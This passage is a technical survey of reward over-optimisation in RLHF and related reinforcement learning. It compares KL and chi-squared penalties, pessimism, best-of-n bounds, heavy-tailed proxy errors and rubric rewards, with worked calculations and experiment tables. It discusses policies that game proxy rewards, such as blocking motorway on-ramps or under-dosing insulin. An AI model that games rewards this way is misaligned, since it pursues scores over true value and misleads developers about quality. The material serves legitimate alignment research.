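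Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got more true reward than the ordinary agents on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the theorem's conditions, and even there the theorem didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal sampling rule.

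### Coverage and pessimism

Capping every ratio is stricter than necessary. A policy can make one obscure answer a thousand times more likely and still hardly ever give it. Theorists who study offline reinforcement learning often use an average ratio instead:

C^π = E_π[π(y) / π₀(y)].

This number measures coverage, meaning how well the base policy's data represent what π does. It equals 1 when the policies are identical, and subtracting 1 from it gives the chi-squared divergence. If ε² is v's mean squared error on the base policy's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

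E_π|v − u| ≤ √(C^π · ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and C^π = 16, for example, v is off by at most 0.4 points on average under π.

To limit regret, we need this to be small for both the rival and the policy that the optimiser chooses. The rival is no problem if some good policy resembles the base policy. The chosen policy is harder because it depends on v's errors. A developer who simply maximises v needs data that cover every policy that doing so might produce.

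Pessimism, which Jin and colleagues proposed for offline reinforcement learning, removes the second requirement. Suppose every score comes with a margin b(y) at least as large as its error, and the optimiser maximises v − b. This lowered score never exceeds u, so the chosen policy's average overestimate is at most zero and drops out of the inequality. The rival's average underestimate remains, and it can't be more than twice the margin:

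regret ≤ 2 · E_π[b], where π is the rival.

The margin has to be small only for outcomes that the rival produces. For all other outcomes, v can be very wrong, as long as the margin is wide enough.

In the earlier example of one well-tested good treatment and ten worthless ones tried once each, maximising the raw estimates picked a worthless treatment 82% of the time. Lowering each estimate by two standard errors reduces that chance to about 1.3%. The good treatment's estimate barely changes, while each of the others drops by 2, so a worthless treatment wins only if its raw estimate was too high by more than 3. The drawback is that an excellent treatment tried only once may also lose. If one were truly worth 2 and its single result showed exactly 2, its lowered estimate would be zero.

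Pessimism therefore adds another answer to the original three candidates: v must be accurate about what one good policy does, and needs only a valid margin of error for everything else. But finding valid margins for a neural network is difficult, because its uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar text are extrapolations too.

### What best-of-n can and can't achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what these ideas imply for a language model that answers one question at a time. The algorithm can draw answers from the base policy and see their v scores and probabilities, but never their true values. For any such algorithm, some problem exists in which its regret is at least

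¼ · √(C · ε²),

where C is a limit on the rival's coverage coefficient. More computation can't beat this, because the obstacle is v's error.

For best-of-n they proved that regret is at most, ignoring constants and a logarithm,

R · C / n + √(n · ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, since more draws make it more likely that at least one answer is as good as the rival's. The second term grows with n, because best-of-n can raise an answer's probability n-fold and with it the average error.

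Even at the best n, regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). If a developer makes ε a thousand times smaller, the lower limit on regret falls a thousandfold, but best-of-n's guarantee improves only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which best-of-n does this badly, so a better proof couldn't improve the guarantee. Best-of-n does come close to the lower limit when no answer is much more likely under the rival than under the base policy. Even then, the developer has to choose n, and the best choice depends on C and ε, which vary from question to question.

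Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. It draws many answers and returns each with a probability close to

π₀(y) · max(0, (v(y) − λ) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Under a KL penalty, the factor that multiplies π₀(y) is exponential in the score. Here it grows only in proportion to the score, and it can't go much above R/β. With a well-chosen β, regret matches the lower limit up to a constant, and the guarantee continues to hold however many answers the algorithm draws. A KL-penalised policy can miss that target at every penalty strength.

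The formula also gives a probability of exactly zero to any answer that scores below λ, and that answer's score has no influence on λ. In the earlier example, where v scored 99% of answers at 1 and the terrible 1% at −1, a KL penalty of strength 1 still left some terrible answers. With β = 1 in the new formula, λ is about −0.01, so none of them remain. Any other scores below λ for the terrible answers would have given the same result.

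In a test on school mathematics problems with an openly available reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't fall.

### Correlated proxies

Average error makes sense only if v and u are on the same scale. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use correlation instead. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in states that the base policy never reaches. A proxy is "hackable" if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy.

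Their main theorem measures gains over the base policy in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The χ² term is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which give how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. True reward has then risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations if χ² is 1, and by at least 0.14 if χ² is 4. If χ² is 9, the bound is negative, so true reward may have fallen.

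Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies in four fairly realistic settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. An unrestrained optimiser blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so cars already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage caused by lockdowns. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The fourth setting was RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

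| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The chi-squared column shows the better of two versions, one counting visits to states and the other counting states and actions together.

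Without a penalty, the optimiser did much worse than the base policy in every environment. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented that, but hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Most of the improvement in these two simulators came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and less came from replacing KL with chi-squared. A KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9 for glucose and −10.24 for the pandemic, better than both chi-squared versions.

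For a chatbot that answers once, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, so the RLHF row is the cleanest comparison of the two divergences. Chi-squared leads by 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by looking at the true reward, something a developer can't do.

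### The worst reward that fits

The theorem above isn't as tight as it could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's states and actions, and calculated which would be worst for a given policy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, this leads to

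true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.63 to 0.9. Subtracting g² removes the part of the policy's movement that raised the proxy, so the penalty applies only to the rest. The improvement is tiny if the policy has moved further for the same proxy gain. At χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain rises only from 0.142 to 0.145.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this worst case. These policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected given their training objective. They also stayed competitive on true reward.

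They also found that the older method's policies still visited some states that the base policy never reached. A correlation measured on the base policy doesn't limit how bad such states could be. The penalty for visiting them is infinite in theory, but the method has to estimate probability ratios with a neural network, and that network hadn't been trained for long enough. Longer training greatly reduced the visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network detected no visits to such states, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have missed them. These guarantees limit probability ratios, which are hardest to estimate where the base policy provides no data.

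### Where a KL penalty fails

Suppose an optimised policy gives a particular answer one time in eight. If the base policy gave it one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is about 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence about 15. If the base policy gave it one time in a million, the KL divergence is 1.35 and the chi-squared divergence is over 15,000. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so it grows slowly as the answer becomes rarer under the base policy.

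Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed how badly this can turn out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They write the proxy v as the true value u plus an error x, so v = u + x, and consider how quickly large errors become rare under the base policy. If the error is light-tailed, such as a normally distributed one, the chance that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows. If it is heavy-tailed, that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

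In one heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error above t under the base policy is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 points to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. With even larger and rarer errors, a policy can make the same gain with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t instead, the two policies above would each have a KL divergence of about 10.

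At least 99% of these policies' answers come from the base policy's usual range, so true value hardly changes. In general, if v is heavy-tailed and u is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward, arbitrarily small KL divergence, and essentially no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse than not optimising. A chi-squared penalty would be large for the policies above, since their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million.

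Light-tailed errors can give the opposite result. If u and x are independent and both light-tailed, and u has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. The same contrast appears if the optimiser accepts outcomes with v above a threshold. Suppose u and x are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Outcomes that score 10 have an average true value of 2, and outcomes that score 100 have an average of 20. Most of the score is error, but more optimisation still brings more true value. If x has a heavy enough tail, very high scores most likely come from huge errors, and as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted outcomes falls back to the average for all outcomes.

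These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more often let both the reward and the divergence grow, possibly raising true value too. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. With the divergence fixed, once the proxy reward is large, the easiest way to raise it further is to make the rare errors more extreme and let the other answers get worse.

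A developer could prevent all this by capping the reward, but that can introduce errors of magnitude like those in the gambles above. If a trading agent's reward is its profit clipped to a fixed range, the agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a smaller one that also falls below the range.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random tokens were light-tailed too.

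Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so a direct search was also run for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but the chatbot would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot and an average reward less than 0.03 points higher. That is a very small gain for such a large divergence, so this kind of reward hacking doesn't seem to be a threat for these two models.

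The evidence concerns the tail of v, and a light-tailed v suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a stronger search might have found higher scores.

### Must the proxy be right everywhere?

Kwa used these theorems to object to Wentworth's rule that a reward model must be approximately correct everywhere. In the independent, light-tailed case, v breaks this rule because its errors have no upper limit and it most overrates the outcomes it scores highest. Yet optimising v harder keeps increasing true value u. Kwa added that this can also happen when errors are heavy-tailed, provided the tail of true value is heavier.

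The reply was that v = u + x assumes too much, because it suggests that the proxy v contains the true value u everywhere, plus some noise. A badly specified proxy may match u on familiar outcomes and be unrelated to it on unfamiliar ones. If u and v are unrelated functions and x is defined as v − u, then x is probably large wherever v is at its maximum, because x was calculated from v. So x isn't independent of u, and the theorem doesn't apply.

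Kwa agreed that independence was probably the weakest part of the argument, but defended the sum as natural in some cases. For example, a proxy might leave out something people value, or include something extra, such as a way to trick the overseer. He also thought it might be enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value.

Kwa and colleagues' own paper shows that this is false. Let u be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose v is exactly right whenever u is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise has a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The chance that an outcome scores above 10 because it is really worth more than 10 is less than one in 10²³, while the chance that it is mediocre and scores above 10 because of a lucky error is about one in two million. Almost every outcome that scores above 10 is therefore mediocre, and raising the threshold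 doesn't help.

This proxy is more accurate than the one with independent errors, where outcomes scoring 10 had an average true value of 2. Correcting the errors about excellent outcomes made the result worse, because those outcomes no longer get the chance overestimates that mediocre ones still get.

In practice, errors seem to depend on value. In experiments where the true reward is known, true value eventually falls under strong optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike.

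### Errors that depend on value

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same sum without assuming a particular optimiser. It mostly assumes independent errors and looks at the correlation between proxy and true value among outcomes whose proxy score passes a high threshold. If true value has an upper limit and errors follow a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution like the 1/t³ example), this correlation can become negative. A bad outcome needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and power-law errors tend to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to it. So among the outcomes that pass, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

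They derive a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. If the overall correlation is 0.9, we shouldn't be more selective than picking the top 49%, which is about as selective as best-of-2. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule applies only to heavy tails. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to about one outcome in 50 billion. The rule is also too cautious in some heavy-tailed cases. In one of their examples, where true value followed a power law as well, selection became unsafe only at about one in four million.

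Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If u and the error are jointly normal and u has the larger variance, stronger selection still raises u without limit, whatever their correlation. For example, if u has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25 and the two are uncorrelated, outcomes that score above a high threshold have an average true value of about 80% of that threshold. A covariance of 0.4 lowers this to 68%, because the error accounts for more of the score. A covariance of −0.4 raises it to 133%, because v underrates good outcomes.

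The result is the opposite in their heavy-tailed example, where true value is never negative and the largest errors tend to come with the lowest true values. As the threshold rises, average true value falls towards zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer once errors depend on true value. If the chance of an error above t is proportional to 1/t², doubling a high threshold cuts average true value to about a quarter of what it was. If the chance is proportional to 1/t⁴, doubling the threshold cuts it to about a sixteenth.

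El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case involves errors on bad outcomes. True value is at most zero, and very bad outcomes are exponentially rare. At every level of true value, v's error averages zero and has the same small variance. Only the tail of the error differs, and it is slightly heavier for worse outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected outcomes goes to minus infinity.

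Almost all of the terrible outcomes in this example have low scores, as Wentworth's loophole requires, and v is right about them on average. But a very small fraction get enormous scores, and a strong optimiser returns those. To rule this out, a developer would have to know how often v makes its most extreme errors about terrible outcomes, but a sample of the base policy's answers will contain few such errors, if any.

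## Errors among the best outputs against errors among the worst

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case depends on a few extreme scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler model without such extremes, which allows a direct comparison between errors about good answers and errors about bad ones. They concluded that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors about the best answers, and that a reward model can misjudge most other answers as long as it ranks the best ones correctly.

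### A proxy that rearranges the scores

In their model, the true value u of the base policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer with a true value of 0.7 is therefore better than 70% of the base policy's answers, and a policy's average true value equals its win rate against the base policy.

The proxy is v = f(u), so two equally good answers always get the same score. The function f can rearrange the scores, but v must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, v could reverse the ranking of all the answers, or of only the best tenth.

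The optimised policy is the same exponential tilting of the base policy as before, with weights e^(v/β) for a KL penalty of strength β. Zhang and colleagues' theorem says that its KL divergence from the base policy is the same for every f:

KL = ((1/β − 1) · e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln β − ln(e^(1/β) − 1).

This is because the divergence depends only on how the scores are spread, and f only changes which answers get which scores. When β is 0.1 or less, the formula is very close to −ln β − 1.

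The policy's average true value does depend on f:

average u = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(t) · e^(t/β) dt / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)).

Here f⁻¹(t) is the true value of the answers that v scores at t. The formula averages these true values with weights proportional to e^(t/β), so an error at a high score changes the average much more than the same error at a low score. With β = 0.1, a score of 1 has 148 times the weight of a score of 0.5 and about 22,000 times the weight of a score of 0. As a result, 63% of the policy's answers come from the top-scoring tenth and over 99% from the top-scoring half.

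Zhang and colleagues plotted their results as curves. The figures below come from putting numbers into their formula and aren't in the paper. A smaller β means stronger optimisation, and the base policy's average is 0.5.

| Proxy | β = 1 (KL 0.04) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.30) | β = 0.01 (KL 3.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.582 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Worst half ranked backwards | 0.566 | 0.898 | 0.990 |
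| Best half ranked backwards | 0.556 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Worst 1% and best 1% swapped | 0.572 | 0.806 | 0.364 |

At β = 0.1, ranking the worst half of the answers backwards causes a loss of 0.002, while ranking the best half backwards causes a loss of 0.305. The second loss is e^(1/(2β)) times the first, which is 148 times at β = 0.1 but only 1.6 times at β = 1. Errors about bad answers therefore matter almost as much as errors about good ones when optimisation is weak.

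When v ranks the best half backwards, true value rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, which is over-optimisation. True value keeps rising if v instead ranks the worst half backwards. The answers in the worst half have both low u and low v, as Wentworth's loophole requires, and the loophole nearly holds here even for a policy that always has some chance of giving low-scoring answers.

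How much of the top must be ranked correctly also depends on β. Zhang and colleagues found that correctly ranking the best 10% is enough for a nearly optimal policy at moderate KL divergence. It isn't enough at β = 0.1, where the average true value is only 0.642 if v ranks the other 90% backwards, because 37% of the policy's answers come from outside the best 10%. At β = 0.02, the same v gives an average of 0.974, compared with 0.980 for a correct proxy. Even at β = 0.1, ranking the best 40% correctly raises the average to 0.893.

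### Bad answers with top scores

In the last row of the table, the proxy is exactly right about 98% of answers, but it swaps the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1%. At β = 0.01 the policy's average true value is 0.364, which is worse than not optimising at all. With still stronger optimisation, this average falls almost to zero.

Nearly all of the harm comes from bad answers that v scores highly, the second row of the earlier four-case table. If v instead moved the best 1% of answers to the bottom and shifted all the others up slightly, the loss would be only about 0.01. Errors about bad answers are harmless in this model only if v still gives those answers low scores.

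A swap like this can arise naturally. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true value and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in the worst output. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. If the base policy rarely produces that output, the reward can still look informative on the base policy's outputs.

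Zhang and colleagues' claim that accurate ranking of the best answers is sufficient depends on v only rearranging the scores. In that case, if the best tenth of answers have the top tenth of scores, no bad answer can have one of those scores. Real reward models aren't restricted in this way. Suppose v is exactly right about the best 99% of answers but scores the worst 1% at 1.5. At β = 0.1, those worst answers make up 94% of the policy's output, and the output's average true value is about 0.06. Perfect accuracy among good answers doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit the scores of bad ones.

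### Rubrics refined on better answers

The base policy rarely produces the best answers, so a developer who wants a reward model to distinguish between them has to find examples elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger language models and used them to write rubrics. Each rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one question. Another language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

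One of their questions describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two strong answers identified a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. A language model then compared them and revised the rubric, adding a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging. Only one answer did so. On the new rubric the two scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

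The experiment varied the answers used to revise the rubrics. The initial rubrics were based on the question alone. Some revisions used one pair of "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or one pair of "great" answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most elaborate rubrics went through four rounds of revision, each using the two answers that scored highest on the current rubric. In the "diverse" version, the candidate answers came from 16 leading models.

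Zhang and colleagues then used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts. They had three main sets of prompts: general prompts that they selected by hand, general prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and medical questions. They also ran a smaller experiment in finance. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. Before training, the base model won 5.2%, 4.1% and 10.8% of these comparisons on the three main sets.

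The last two columns below give the rubrics' accuracy, meaning how often they agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Both answers came from Qwen3-8B in the "high-reward region" and from the base model in the "low-reward region".

| Rubrics refined on | Selected prompts, win rate | LMArena, win rate | Health, win rate | Accuracy, high region | Accuracy, low region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
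| Nothing (initial) | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better examples gave better policies on all three sets and delayed over-optimisation. In longer runs on the medical questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics from a single pair got rapidly worse after about 60 training steps. With the great and diverse rubrics, the decline began at about step 160. The finance runs showed a similar delay.

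### Did accuracy at the top cause the improvement?

The best evidence that accuracy mattered more in the high region comes from comparing one good pair with one great pair. The good pair improved accuracy more in the low region, and the great pair improved it more in the high region. The great pair produced the better policy on every set. On health, its win rate was 26.5%, against 22.4% for the good pair.

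The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Moving from great pairs to great and diverse pairs lowered accuracy in the high region from 49.2% to 47.9% and raised it in the low region from 68.9% to 69.8%, but win rates rose on all three sets. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Across the whole table, accuracy rose in both regions, by at most 8.9 points in the high region and 3.6 in the low region. Nobody tried making rubrics worse in the low region while leaving the high region unchanged, which would test the theorem's prediction directly.

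The "low-reward region" also consists of ordinary answers from the base model, so it is not very low. The theorem's whole scale, from 0 to 1, describes such answers. Early in training the policy gives mostly these answers, so being able to rank them is useful. Both columns compare answers from the same model, so they don't measure how often a rubric scores a bad answer above a good one, which was the most damaging error in the calculations above. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of a rubric's weight tends to reward answers for including things. Rubrics could therefore be prone to this error, since an answer could include everything on the list and also contain a dangerous falsehood.

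Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so an accuracy of 40.3% is not necessarily worse than chance. Ties have a different effect from backwards rankings. If v put the best half of answers in random order instead of backwards, average true value at β = 0.1 would be 0.748 instead of 0.595, and with stronger optimisation it would level off at 0.75 without falling. So ties among the best answers can explain why a policy stops improving, but not why it gets worse after 60 steps, which requires some worse answers to have scored higher than better ones.

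Tied scores can become more common during training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to alternate between answering questions and writing rubrics. All the answers to a prompt got the same score in 27% to 32% of cases up to step 800, and in 44% by step 1,000. The policy learns nothing from such prompts, because the training algorithm relies on differences in score. Chen and colleagues point out that either a poor rubric or nearly identical answers could produce a tie.

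The results also depend on GPT-4.1's judgment, because it wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences used to measure their accuracy, and decided the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that disagreements between a rubric writer and a separate judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the example answers. But this makes GPT-4.1's opinion their true value function, so a policy that learned to please GPT-4.1 in superficial ways would look like a success. Somewhat reassuringly, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the great and diverse ones, although one good pair lowered them slightly, to 0.291.

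### Great answers from another model

If accuracy matters most among the best answers, training a reward model on excellent answers might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the medical questions. They trained one reward model on pairs of answers by the base policy, which they call on-policy data because the answers came from the policy about to be trained. They trained a second on off-policy pairs, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third on both. GPT-4.1 labelled all the preferences.

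| Reward model trained on | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The excellent answers alone produced a worse policy than the base policy's own answers, which were mostly mediocre. Adding them to the base policy's answers raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing that appeal to the judge.

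Another possible explanation is that a reward model trained only on excellent answers has learned nothing about ordinary or bad ones, so its scores for the base policy's answers are extrapolations, and some may be much too high. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, with 5,000 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues mention that others have successfully trained reward models on up to 20 million off-policy samples.

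The reward model trained on the base policy's answers beat the initial rubrics and roughly matched those refined on one great pair, so these results don't show that rubrics are better than reward models in general. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites the theorem to explain why "scalar" rewards, which reduce an answer's quality to a single number, fail where rubrics succeed. But the theorem applies to any proxy v, however a developer obtains it, and Zhang and colleagues' rubrics also produced a single number for each answer.

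### When equally good answers get different scores

The theorem assumes that v depends only on true value. In practice, v also depends on things like length, tone and apologies, so two equally good answers can get very different scores.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-n without this assumption. Let Q(t) be the average true value of answers at position t in the proxy's ranking, so that Q(0.99) is the average for answers that outscore 99% of the others. The average true value of best-of-n is then

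∫₀¹ Q(t) · n · t^(n−1) dt.

This formula has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' formula, but with the average Q(t) in place of f⁻¹(t) and different weights. The top again dominates, with 47% of the weight above the 99th percentile when n = 64. However, the proxy determines the ranking, so the answers at the top are not necessarily good.

Suppose 90% of answers are worth 1 and 10% are worth 0, and v's scores are right on average for both kinds. Its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the good answers and 1 for the bad ones. Among answers that score above 1, 97% are good. Above 2, 90% are good, the same as among all answers. Above 3, only 17% are good, because a bad answer needs an error of three standard deviations to score that high and a good one needs an error of four. Smaller errors on the bad answers would raise this share, but more accurate scores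 for the good answers would lower it further, as in Kwa and colleagues' example with mediocre outcomes.

Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n can end up worse than random choice in this way if the errors vary most among bad outputs, even when the errors are normally distributed. They simulated six such cases with up to 512 samples. In four of them, true value peaked and then clearly fell, and in the worst case it ended up below that of random selection. The proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83% in one of the four.

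They then looked for the same problem in existing data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, where the correctness of every answer was known, and found that it was uncommon. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as average. In the other six, all on coding tasks, incorrect programs were more common in the top-scoring eighth than overall. In three of these, the top-scoring program out of 32 was correct less often than one chosen at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points.

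Gui and colleagues also tested whether accuracy at the top predicts these failures better than overall accuracy does. They used half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether the limit helped. They then compared the measures by how often each rated a case where the limit helped as riskier than one where it didn't. Accuracy at the top did this 98.3% of the time and overall ranking accuracy 97.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests, so there was little data to separate the two measures. They may also have performed similarly because reward models that misjudge the best answers usually misjudge the others too. Accuracy likewise rose in both regions when Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics.

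## Which errors gradient training ignores

The calculations so far mostly describe where optimisation ends up, such as the outcome with the highest score or the ideal policy under a KL penalty, but training may stop long before it gets there. Policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for the last step of RLHF, start from the base policy and shift probability between answers in small steps. An answer gains probability faster if the policy already gives it often and if its score is far above the policy's current average.

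An error in v can therefore be harmless because training never acts on it, or it can cause damage that a perfect optimiser would avoid. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sorted reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones on this basis.

### How probability moves

Their model policy gives each answer a number called a logit, and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^logit. Each answer y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and its logit is a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts the weights. If V is the policy's current average score, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, then the logit of y changes at the rate

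π(y) · (v(y) − V) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · (v(z) − V) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum covers every other answer z.

The first term is y's effect on itself, which is positive when y scores above average. The sum is the effect of other answers on y. If y shares features with a common answer that scores well, y also becomes more likely, whatever its own score.

Suppose answers share no features and every feature list has length one, so there is no spillover. An answer with 5% probability and a one-point lead over the average gains 0.05 per unit of time. An answer with 50% probability and a lead of only 0.2 points gains 0.1, twice as fast.

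### Scores below the average

In this model, the policy's average score, V, never falls during training. An answer that scores below the base policy's average therefore stays below average, and its own score always pushes its logit down. Shang and colleagues conclude that an error is usually benign if the mistaken score is below that initial average. The exceptions are when the answer is really the best one, so training steers the policy away from it, and when spillover from similar answers raises its logit anyway.

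This resembles Wentworth's loophole, but the requirement is stricter. An error about a bad answer is harmless with a perfect optimiser if the answer still scores below the best one available, whereas with gradient training the answer has to score below the base policy's average.

The size of the error can still matter, because every score contributes to V. If v were −1000 instead of −1 for an answer with a probability of 15%, V would fall by about 150 points. Almost every other answer, even a bad one, would then score above average, and the most common of these answers would gain probability fastest. Shang and colleagues restrict all scores to the range from −1 to 1, which rules out such extreme errors.

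### Answers the base policy rarely gives

An error about a very unlikely answer can also be benign, because the answer's probability multiplies its effect. Suppose v and u differ only on a set of answers Z, and we train one copy of the policy on v and another on u. Shang and colleagues' Proposition 2 says that up to time T, the two copies differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of answers, provided that

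π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature list. The proof shows that the probability of Z can't grow faster than e^(4B²t), and that the two gradients differ only in proportion to that probability.

This guarantee weakens very quickly as T grows. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the initial probability of the misjudged answers must be below about 5 in 10 million at T = 1, 2 in 100 billion at T = 2, and about one in 10¹⁵ at T = 3. Little training happens in that time. In the example above, the 5% answer gains only 0.05 per unit of time, which by itself would raise its probability to about 5.2%.

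The proposition must hold even under the worst possible spillover. Without spillover, an answer with initial probability p that scores one point above all the others takes roughly 1/p units of time to become common, so a one-in-a-million answer would take about a million units. But if answers that cite invented trials share most of their features with answers that cite real ones, rewarding real citations would also make invented ones more likely, even if the policy had hardly ever produced one.

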